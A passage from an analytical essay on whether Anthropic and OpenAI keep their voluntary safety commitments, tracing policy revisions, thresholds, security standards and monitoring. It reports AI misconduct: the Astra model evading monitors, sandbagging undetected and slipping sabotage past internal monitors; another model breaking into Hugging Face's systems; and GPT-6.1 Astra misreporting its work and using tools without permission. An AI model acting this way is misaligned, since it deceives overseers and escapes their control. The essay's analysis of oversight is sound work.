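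A legal minimum would also leave open how to treat promises that exceed it. If the law required security against criminal groups and Alder also promised security against states, a fine for missing the higher target would still give Alder a reason to promise less. The legislature could fine developers only for missing the minimum, but then Alder's promise to keep out states would remain voluntary.

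## Whether demanding commitments last until they fall due: Anthropic's record

Any promise that goes further than the law requires is voluntary, so the best evidence of how long such promises last is how developers have treated earlier ones. Anthropic has the longest record. It has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023 and logs the differences between them, which makes its retreats easier to find than those of a company that publishes less. Three times it loosened or removed a demanding commitment shortly before, or perhaps just as, the commitment fell due.

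### Defining the fourth safety level

Anthropic's 2023 policy described ASL-3 in detail and committed the company to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the definition had to include the capabilities that would require the new level and "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close. Anthropic was supposed to have both before it trained an ASL-3 model. Without them, a company could unknowingly train a model that had already passed the next threshold.

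Anthropic dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, in version 2.1. It explained in the changelog that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so defining a whole level in advance would add needless complexity. Instead, it promised to reconsider its full list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

Seven weeks later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. The company recalls that when it launched its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it already thought its next models might need ASL-3. The deadline for the promise was the training of an ASL-3 model, which comes well before release, so the promise may already have been due when the company dropped it.

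Anthropic stated the decision explicitly in the policy document's changelog. The summary for the same date on its website describes "minor updates" and mentions the new promise to reconsider thresholds, but not the old promise it replaced. When Obsolete asked about this, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 version, which had redefined the ASLs as sets of safeguards. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could update its commitments at any time, saying that changes had to go through a defined process.

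After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Version 2.1 had indeed introduced one threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, and another for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. So Anthropic had delivered the part of the promise about capabilities, but not the warning tests. In February 2026, Anthropic still described its higher levels as "largely undefined", and it then stopped defining future levels.

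Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 fits awkwardly with the theory that companies drop promises because keeping them is demanding. Writing a definition takes some staff time and delays nothing. But a detailed definition would have made clear to everyone what security the company needed next, and Karnofsky has since said that the company saw no plausible way to provide that security without something like a pause. Someone grading the promise in 2023 would probably have rated it easy to keep, and would have been wrong because of the security requirements that followed from it.

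Anthropic had already changed smaller promises after missing them. In October 2024 it reported three shortfalls besides its late round of tests. It had replaced some tests of autonomy without clearly updating the policy that named them. Some of its tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. And in one area it hadn't designed the tests to give warning while models were still a sixfold scale-up away from danger, as the policy required. It responded to the missing techniques by tracking such gaps. For the other two shortfalls, it changed the policy's text, replacing the sixfold margin with a general requirement to estimate how quickly models would improve. Anthropic judged that all of these shortfalls posed minimal risk. It dropped the margin because nobody could yet measure it reliably, which is a good reason, but one the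 company could have discovered before it made the promise.

### Eight days before ASL-3

The ASL-3 security standard at first explicitly excluded only one kind of insider from the threats it covered: "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly skilled employees working for a foreign government. On 14 May 2025, eight days before putting the standard into effect, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all "sophisticated insiders" and all state-compromised ones.

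Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that jailbreaks were a likelier route to biological weapons than model theft, and that relatively few employees could steal a model. The other models ASL-3 covered were those that could automate junior research work. For these, Anthropic thought the danger was sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't require theft.

Ryan Greenblatt thought the change might be large. As he read it, Anthropic no longer had to protect its weights from employees who had access to "systems that process model weights", a phrase it hadn't explained. If the phrase covered everyone who worked with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, it could include a high proportion of the technical staff. The change could also weaken the defence against criminals, who often break into a company by hacking an employee and using that person's access. Employees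 can check their company's security by asking themselves how they would steal the weights, but once the standard stops covering employees, a worrying answer no longer shows that the company is in breach.

He had some sympathy for the argument about biological weapons, although he thought someone might steal a model for its commercial value and let it spread. He was more worried about AI research. ASL-3 security had to be good enough for every model below the next threshold, and he guessed that Anthropic might not require anything stronger until its models were making AI research about five times faster. A careless or hostile developer would gain a lot by stealing such a model.

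Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had been in breach of its policy before changing it, and asked why else the company would have lowered the standard. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model needed it. If Anthropic reached that point with Opus 4 before 14 May, and its security met the new standard but not the old one, it was violating the policy until the change.

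He granted that there were innocent answers:

- Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up. It could, for example, have deleted all copies of the weights outside secure storage until the policy changed.
- A last-minute security review might have found a weakness, which the company covered with stopgaps while it amended the policy.
- Anthropic might have decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 only after the amendment. That would have left at most eight days before the release, and Greenblatt hoped it wasn't what had happened.

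Anthropic's announcement of the new protections doesn't settle the question. In it, Anthropic called them a precaution because it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them. But the policy it describes requires the higher standard whenever Anthropic hasn't determined that a model is far enough below a threshold. The protections were therefore compulsory from the day Anthropic could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3, and the announcement doesn't give that date.

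Karnofsky's later account fits either explanation. He says staff read the standard in two ways. If so, the amendment may only have settled which employees it covered. But he also thinks the stricter reading was unrealistic, so if that reading was correct, Anthropic relaxed a requirement it was about to fail.

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt defended late revision, and there is a reasonable case for it. A company learns most about a safeguard while building it, so if a requirement is mistaken, the staff will often find out in the last few weeks before the deadline. A ban on late changes would force them to build something useless, or to make all their changes earlier, when they knew less. But those weeks are also when the requirement is the biggest obstacle to a release. Good and bad reasons for a change both tend to arise then, and an outsider who sees only the date can't tell which kind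 led to it. Anthropic published its reason for this change, so people could dispute it, but it didn't publish the facts about its security that would have shown whether it needed the change.

Employees' access to the weights was still restricted after the amendment. Anthropic put more than 100 security controls in place, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights, and said it would keep working on more sophisticated insider threats. Greenblatt himself thought other companies' security commitments were worse. The 2026 policy brings back strong protection against insiders, but as a recommendation to the whole industry that Anthropic doesn't promise to meet on its own. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic says, even a malicious employee with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, should get no significant help in causing a catastrophe.

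### What version 3 removed and kept

Anthropic's original pause commitment was less direct than its reputation suggests. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 text, in which the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's scaling outran its safety procedures. The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment, leaving only duties to delay that depend on what competitors do.

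Anthropic also moved protection against theft by states out of its own commitments and into its recommendations for the industry. The difference is clearest at the threshold for automated research, where the recommendation calls for a result. A developer should be able to argue strongly that no user or thief, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for that threshold is a list of activities, which are to complete experimental security projects, keep and analyse records of its AI development, assess its models' alignment, and publish what it finds. Anthropic could do all of this on time and still have a model that a foreign government can steal.

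Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections. It promises filters at least as robust as the first ones it deployed and says it will maintain or improve the other protections, though the details may change. Of its demanding promises from 2023, this one has lasted best. Anthropic built the filters partly because its policy required them, and several competitors later adopted something similar. But it admitted in August 2026 that the filters had been off on the contractors' platforms, which it had overlooked.

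Risk Reports are the main addition. Every three to six months, Anthropic has to assess the danger from its models and explain whether their benefits justify it. It must also report where its practice has departed from what it described in the previous report. In some circumstances, an outside reviewer has to review the report and publish a response, including an opinion on whether the company has redacted too much. Roughly once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether those procedures made anything safer.

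In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accepted that nobody can know all the red lines in advance, but thought it a bad sign that Anthropic couldn't name any. He concluded that the company had "almost no meaningful commitments" left about releasing models. The new promises mostly concern what Anthropic will publish and who will read it, and the company can keep those promises no matter how dangerous the model is.

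Anthropic gave several reasons for the change, including unclear evidence of danger, a hostile political climate, and safeguards that one company might be unable to provide alone. It said it wanted to act "before we reach these higher levels". The announcement came in the same week as a public dispute with the Pentagon over restrictions on the military use of Claude. The dispute could have affected the timing, but Karnofsky's statement that he had been pressing for the change since February 2025 is good evidence that the dispute didn't cause it.

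His date also means that for a year, Anthropic's published policy contained a pause commitment that a senior employee was working to remove. Over the same period, the company dropped its promise to define ASL-4 and narrowed the security standard, each time describing the update as minor. In the online discussion of Greenblatt's May 2025 criticism, one participant predicted that Anthropic would avoid openly violating its policy by working within the text, editing it in defensible ways, or loosening it substantially and explaining that other developers were taking fewer precautions. Nine months later, Anthropic loosened the policy substantially and gave that explanation.

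### The research threshold

Anthropic amended version 3 four times between April and July 2026. Its policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4 as current.

| Version | Date (2026) | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Defines the research threshold as a doubling in the pace of AI progress; confirms that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews; requires its approval of the reviewers |
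| 3.3 | 26 May | Rewrites the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Narrows the research threshold; gives complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, where previously all regular-clearance staff received them; requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions |

These changes were not all in the same direction. Version 3.2 gave the Trust powers it had lacked. Version 3.3 is hard to classify as stricter or looser. In February, Anthropic's Roadmap had described the concern as weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The policy now covers weapons that could do about as much damage, which is stricter. But it now applies only if the model could replace a world-leading specialist throughout the weapon's design and deployment, which may be a higher bar than giving significant help.

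The research threshold matters most because it triggers the most demanding safeguards and Anthropic was approaching it. Under the 2025 policy, models reached the lower of two research thresholds if they could fully automate the work of a junior researcher, and the higher one if they caused a dramatic acceleration in AI development. Anthropic had found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the lower threshold, which is no longer in the policy. The test is now whether AI could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or whether progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly include automation.

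Anthropic had to clarify what "doubled" meant. Version 3.0 described fitting two years of progress into one, and some readers weren't sure whether this meant twice the progress or twice the output per researcher. Version 3.1 specified twice the progress. That is harder to reach because progress also depends on things like computing power, so doubling researchers' output won't necessarily double the pace of progress. In the policy's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years would produce an 81-fold gain, so a developer crosses the threshold if it achieves about that much in one year.

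Version 3.4 also ruled out cases where AI tools only keep progress from slowing. If progress would have fallen to half its normal pace this year, but AI tools kept it at the normal pace, the tools would have doubled the speed of progress compared with what it would have been. The threshold still wouldn't be met, because the pace hadn't risen. Anthropic chose this rule because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which it has less reason to expect when the pace is steady.

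This seems right as an account of what the threshold is for, but the timing is less reassuring. The revision took effect on 8 July, and the next Risk Report, which covered models as of 15 July, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR saw the private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. In the policy's example, 1.97 years of progress in one year would be a gain of about 76-fold, while a doubling would be 81-fold. These figures are so close that small choices about how to measure the baseline could change the result. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold in July.

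Anthropic was at least more open about this change than about those of 2025. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the changes to the company's policy since the previous report near the beginning, starting with the research threshold. METR also carried out its review before the policy required one. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from what METR published, and used that right to withhold forecasts for its future models. Those forecasts became important on 10 November, when the company declared the threshold met based on what it expected from future models.

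That was eight and a half months after version 3.0. When Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, it was therefore further from falling due than the promise to define ASL-4 or the insider rule had been, but not by the up to two years that Anthropic's leaders had thought possible. If Anthropic had kept the policy unchanged, it would have spent the autumn of 2026 arguing about whether it had to pause, just before selling shares to the public.

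Instead it chose a short delay. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January to gain time for security work. Constantin adds that it moved more than 100 staff to safety. The 2023 policy was meant to bring about steps like these, and Anthropic took them without being obliged to. But a pause under the old commitment would have lasted until the safeguards were adequate, while this delay has a planned end. Amodei calls the company's recent voluntary steps a beginning and hopes "to formalize" them over time.

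### The first Roadmap goals

Anthropic presented the Roadmap as a set of promises it could keep. By early December 2026, seven of the Roadmap's dated goals had fallen due or been completed early.

| Goal | First deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met; logged on 2 April |
| Write an internal report on keeping customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
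| Finish the first phase of a high-security prototype | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then mostly met |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Met; logged on 8 July |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Uphold Claude's constitution through oversight and testing | 1 October 2026 | Partly met; retired on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside contestants can | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |

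Anthropic met five of the seven more or less as first written, although it logged two of them a little after the deadline and so may have been slightly late. That is a much better record than the three earlier episodes suggest, but the comparison is unfair to the old policy, because those episodes stand out precisely because Anthropic changed its promises. Anthropic also made a demanding promise to build filters against biological weapons, and it delivered them. More recently, it pledged to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and did so for the next one.

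The goals also differ a lot in difficulty. Some only required Anthropic to begin a project or write a report, which a company of its size could hardly fail to do. Another gave it six weeks after the report on data to set a new goal or announce that it wouldn't, and it announced that it wouldn't. A promise like that is almost certain to be kept and removes very little risk. Anthropic can likewise meet one of its current goals, a policy framework on the pace of AI development due on 15 January 2027, by explaining why it decided not to publish one.

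The contest to find jailbreaks was a real test because Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would succeed and had said in advance how it would measure success. Anthropic reports that the automated system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other, and that it took a day or two where the human contestants had taken weeks or months. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and hasn't yet published the details. The company also took its tool for checking outputs beyond a demonstration and now uses it on all its internal model traffic, where it has caught one harmless fault.

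The high-security prototype was the first commitment to slip. Anthropic postponed the deadline ten days before it fell due, which looks much like the pattern of 2025, except that the company kept to the new date and completed most of the work. The commitment failed under a strict definition of fulfilment, which requires a promise to be met as first written. To someone who cares mainly about security, the delay of four and a half months would matter less than the decision to leave out physical protection.

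Anthropic did worst on the constitution goal. In July, it changed the start of the 90-day period for updating the public version of the document from relevant internal changes to the deployment of a model trained on the new text, which will usually be later. By October it had stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the constitution because the checks had found nothing that its other reviews missed, which is a sensible reason. It had also done less than it intended to test its arguments for the model's alignment, and it gave no comparable reason for this. It retired the goal 18 days after the deadline while it considered what would work better.

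As a result, the Roadmap had no dated goal specifically for alignment when Anthropic declared the research threshold met three weeks later. Anthropic had said in the Roadmap that its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up research as soon as early 2027, and it expected to have accomplished most of its goals by then, but the threshold came sooner. Two of the more ambitious goals are still open and due on 1 January 2027: a system that investigates attacks with little or no human help, and comprehensive monitoring of Anthropic's own AI development, including what its employees and models do. A third, a broad improvement in security, isn't due until July.

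## Whether demanding commitments last until they fall due: OpenAI's record

OpenAI has published two versions of its Preparedness Framework, a trial version in December 2023 and the current one in April 2025. It has made fewer revisions than Anthropic, but the 2025 revision changed a great deal at once. In August 2026, OpenAI's strictest commitment fell due, or came very close to it, while it was still in the framework. Anthropic avoided that situation by revising its policy early.

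### What changed in April 2025

In the first version, OpenAI (2023) promised to score each model, with and without safeguards, as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. It also promised not to release a model that scored above Medium with safeguards, and to stop developing one that still scored Critical with them.

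Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards, when it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. This overstates the change, because the old limit applied to a model's risk score after safeguards were in place. Under either version, OpenAI could release a dangerous model if its safeguards were good enough.

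OpenAI made a bigger change to how it decides whether the filters are good enough. It used to rerun its capability tests on the protected model, a method it now calls flawed. A model that refuses a tester's plain request will get a low score even if an attacker could get the same help with a jailbreak. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard and asks whether together they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This method is better, but there is no longer a score the model has to reach, so outsiders can't say what result would prevent a release.

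OpenAI made this change about two months before it announced that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology. It rewrote its release rule shortly before needing it, much as Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before ASL-3. OpenAI did acknowledge the timing, writing in the new text that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create serious risks.

The other changes went in both directions.

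| Subject | 2023 version | 2025 version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests during training | At least every time effective computing power doubles | At a point OpenAI selects, if it expects severe risk | Looser |
| Persuasion | One of the four scored risks | Left to usage rules and monitoring | Dropped |
| Safety drills | Part of the framework | Given lower priority in favour of continuous attacks on its own safeguards | Looser, perhaps |
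| Misaligned models inside the company | Barely covered | Safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity | Stricter |
| Critical models | No further development unless safeguards lower the score | No further development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards | Unclear, and not yet due |

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed another reduction. In 2023 OpenAI planned to fine-tune its models for dangerous tasks before testing them, to find out the worst they could do. Fine-tuning is extra training on a narrow subject, which could make a model better at such tasks. Adler complained that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, and that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

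The text largely supports Adler. It mentions fine-tuning as something testers might do if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights. In a footnote, OpenAI adds that fine-tuned versions of a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless it has reason to suspect a significant jump in ability. None of the 12 items in its change log mentions this. But OpenAI still lists offering fine-tuning to customers as a change that can require a new assessment. Adler was happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework, which he noted it wasn't strictly required to do.

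OpenAI was more open about dropping persuasion. Its old Critical threshold, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide remedies. Mowshowitz agreed that society had a role but didn't think this excused OpenAI. An outside safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that the decision was reasonable because persuasion is vague and hard to test before release.

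Miranda Bogen, who directs an AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, thought it would be a troubling trend if companies gave up on risks just as their models approached them. There was some reason to worry, because OpenAI's 2024 report on o1 had rated the model's persuasion risk Medium, one step below the level that would have prevented release. But Medium was a broad category, and no evidence shows that OpenAI expected its models to exceed it soon.

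The clearest improvement concerned models that might act against their developer's wishes. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman complained that the old version had a single frustrating sentence on this, and he thought the new attention to misaligned models inside the company was much better. But he found the proposed safeguards inadequate. Because OpenAI generally didn't say how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked, he concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That criticism became important when a model reached the top threshold.

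### Astra and the duty to halt

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks that use them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before.

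Further tests led OpenAI to confirm on 1 September that Astra was Critical. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark that required writing attacks to exploit known flaws. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer running the browser.

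The April 2025 framework was still in force. It required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level, and to judge its safeguards sufficient during development and before release.

OpenAI slowed down considerably but did not stop all work on Astra. Some of the pauses had another cause, which was that during a test that summer, a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes most of the measures that followed.

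| What OpenAI did | What it was responding to | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face breach | Two weeks |
| Paused work with Astra that didn't meet new security rules | The finding that Astra might be Critical | Until the work met the rules; much of it was still paused on 18 August |
| Monitored every use of Astra with tools, where it had required this only for training and tests | The finding that Astra might be Critical | Continued after release |
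| Held back a large training run | Both | Until 28 August |

Whether this satisfied the promise to halt depends on when the promise fell due. OpenAI restarted the large run four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical, and it had continued smaller-scale work throughout. If the duty to halt began on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical, continuing the smaller-scale work looks like a breach unless OpenAI had already specified its Critical safeguards.

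But unlike Anthropic's policy, the framework doesn't treat uncertainty as crossing the threshold. It requires extra safeguards for a model that OpenAI expects to become Critical, but doesn't clearly require a halt. On that reading, the duty to halt began on 1 September, and OpenAI could say it had specified the safeguards by then.

The promise was also easier to meet than it sounds. OpenAI could resume once it had specified a standard, and it chose the standard. The closest it came to publishing one was a section of the 1 September announcement, which covers the dangers of attackers using the model and of the model taking harmful actions on its own. OpenAI described its protections against each but didn't say how far they had to reduce the risk. By contrast, a pause under Anthropic's old policy might have lasted years, because Anthropic didn't know how to build the required security.

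Even so, OpenAI put considerable effort into security, and said the new rules had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It isolated risky work from the internet, restricted access, and encrypted model files. Its monitoring system examined a model's internal activity at every word fragment and passed suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI expected staff to pause the work if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was false.

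OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this "a fifth of the machine, spent watching the machine". That overstates it, because the figure applies only to the computing power that models use to produce their output while OpenAI monitors them. If this monitored work accounted for half of a company's computing, monitoring would add about 10% to the total. This is still a large recurring expense for a safeguard that OpenAI chose to extend to customers, who never asked for it.

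### The grounds for releasing Astra

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first saying that it might be Critical and two days after confirming that it was. OpenAI had concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI's evidence came mostly from comparing Astra with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, while Sol refused 59%. Separate classifiers were meant to catch some of the requests that the models didn't refuse. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking exercises in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. With its normal safeguards off, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

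OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give wider access later to people defending computer systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. A business would not launch its best product this way without a strong reason.

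However, OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol because it had more control over the written reasoning that the monitors examine. When OpenAI told it to evade detection, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without getting caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI was reassured that this happened mainly when testers asked for it, and that Astra otherwise broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. That is reasonable, but the expensive monitoring would still be least reliable against a model that was trying to avoid it.

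The published framework set no standard for judging whether these results were good enough. Its appendix gives examples of evidence that could support releasing a High model but none for a Critical one. The judgement went through OpenAI's internal advisory group to its leadership, as for any other release.

The 2023 version would have required a score of Medium with safeguards on. The version of Astra for ordinary users might have passed, since it refuses most dangerous requests. OpenAI deliberately left the version for vetted defenders with the abilities that made Astra Critical, so it would have had to argue that choosing its users carefully lowered the risk by two levels, and it might have succeeded.

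### Stricter rules, but no new framework

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it didn't. On 18 August 2026 it said the framework would "evolve", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that a rewrite was under way. Sixteen days later OpenAI released Astra under the old version.

OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices" on 28 September, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In November, it described its safeguards again in *Managing frontier AI risk*, this time from training through release. OpenAI appears not to have published a new version of the framework by early December.

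OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than a promise, so missing it wasn't a breach. One advantage of the delay is that nobody can accuse OpenAI of lowering its written requirements to fit Astra. But it also left outsiders without a Critical standard to compare the model with when they most needed one.

OpenAI's September guidelines suggest that the new text will be more demanding. They require a structured safety argument, with evidence, before the company starts or continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Bu reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article, that a member of another team must then write a dissenting report on any flaws in the argument. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review it, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds in time to a serious alert.

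The vetoes are a big change from the 2025 framework, under which OpenAI's leadership could overrule its safety advisers or decide without them. But the people who hold the vetoes work for OpenAI, and the company presented these measures as initial guidelines that it was putting into practice and expected to revise. The measures currently go beyond what the framework requires, and OpenAI can relax them without amending it.

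### The model OpenAI shelved

On the day it published the guidelines, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse in two respects. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it would go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

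OpenAI shelved its newest model and confirmed that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). This is good evidence that the company will give up a finished product for safety reasons, because the model was weeks from launch, competitors were releasing models quickly, and no law required OpenAI to wait.

Withholding the model was partly in OpenAI's own interest. A model that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and another incident would have been especially damaging after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI was also already working on models it expected to be more capable, so it gave up sales of this one for a while rather than years of revenue. These reasons don't make the decision insincere, but holding back a model that customers would have been delighted with would have been harder.

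It is also hard to credit the decision to a published commitment. The framework requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour in very capable models, and before releasing the first Astra, OpenAI had said such models needed "a very high standard for alignment". But it didn't publish a level of honesty or obedience that a model had to reach. Jain's explanation suggests that OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra partly by whether it was worse than the previous model. If OpenAI had decided the regression was tolerable and released the model, no outsider could have shown that it had broken a commitment.

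The published framework had more influence on OpenAI's response in August. OpenAI had defined a Critical cyber model more than two and a half years earlier, in December 2023. Once it couldn't rule out that Astra met the definition, it tightened security, monitored all of Astra's tool use, and told the public within a day. Without the threshold, OpenAI could have treated Astra as another gradual improvement on Sol, and nobody outside the company would have known that it saw a difference in kind.

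However, the breach prompted the two-week training pause and showed a weakness in the framework, which gives little protection when OpenAI doesn't recognise that a model is dangerous. OpenAI had neither designated the escaped model as Critical nor been monitoring it. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said this was because OpenAI had underestimated the model.

OpenAI told Axios that the new measures were part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the breach, and the steps it took over Astra partly support this. The framework set a threshold that should trigger a response, and the company's staff decided how large the response would be. As far as outsiders can judge, the staff chose well for safety in August and September, but they could have chosen otherwise.

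### A fifth of the computing power

An earlier OpenAI promise left much less to judgement. In July 2023 the company set up a team to work on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised to give this work 20% of the computing power it had already secured, over the next four years. Few commitments by AI developers have included both an amount and a period. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

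The team lasted less than a year. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had at times been "struggling for compute". A few days later, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for processors and had never come close to giving it 20%. Kahn's sources were people familiar with the team, who may have had grievances, but their account matches Leike's.

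OpenAI had announced the pledge separately from its safety framework and didn't publish an amended version. If Kahn's sources are right, the company was failing to keep the promise as written, which is closer to breaking it than relaxing it. Because the pledge included a number, the reported shortfall was easy to describe, but only insiders could see it.

The 20% figure was also unclear. Kahn's sources said that nobody had explained how to calculate it. The pledge covered a share of the computing power secured by July 2023, so it didn't grow as the company did. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023 and tripled its supply every year. The team would be due 20 units, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread them evenly over four years. That would be 5% of the company's computing power in the first year, but only about 0.2% in the fourth.

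The promise was therefore hardest to keep at the start, when computing power was scarcest, and would have become steadily easier. OpenAI disbanded the team while the promise was still hard to keep. The four years don't end until July 2027, and OpenAI has grown so much that it may already have used more than the promised amount of computing power on alignment research across the company. Outsiders can't tell whether it has, because there is no longer a team to receive the computing power and no agreed way to count it.

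## Whether outsiders can tell in advance which commitments will be kept

OpenAI's computing pledge came with a specific amount, a time period and two well-known leaders, so a grader in 2023 might reasonably have expected the company to keep it. A grader can make a better prediction by starting with how often AI companies have kept similar promises, then adjusting for what outsiders can see of the particular promise and company.

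### Promises to the White House and at Seoul

The White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it met. Two people independently scored every company and agreed on about three quarters of the marks.

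The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the leading developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 23% in their results, because they list Palantir among 11 companies with no points in one place and give it full marks in another. The second-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses. Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%, but many earned those points because they didn't make audio or images.

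Companies may break their hardest promises most often. Some evidence for this is that the six Forum members, which all develop models, averaged only 44% on protecting weights, probably the most demanding of the eight commitments. Scores for the full group are weaker evidence because some of those companies hardly develop models. A low score also doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, since a company with good security has a reason not to describe it.

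The true rate of fulfilment could be above or below 53%, because the grades rely on public disclosure. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company that got no points for one of the others may have kept it without saying so. A point can also mean little. Meta got one for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Every company reported what its models can do, but it would have done so anyway to sell them. The companies also said they would act on these promises immediately, whereas the hardest promises in a safety framework fall due later, when keeping them may require far greater sacrifices.

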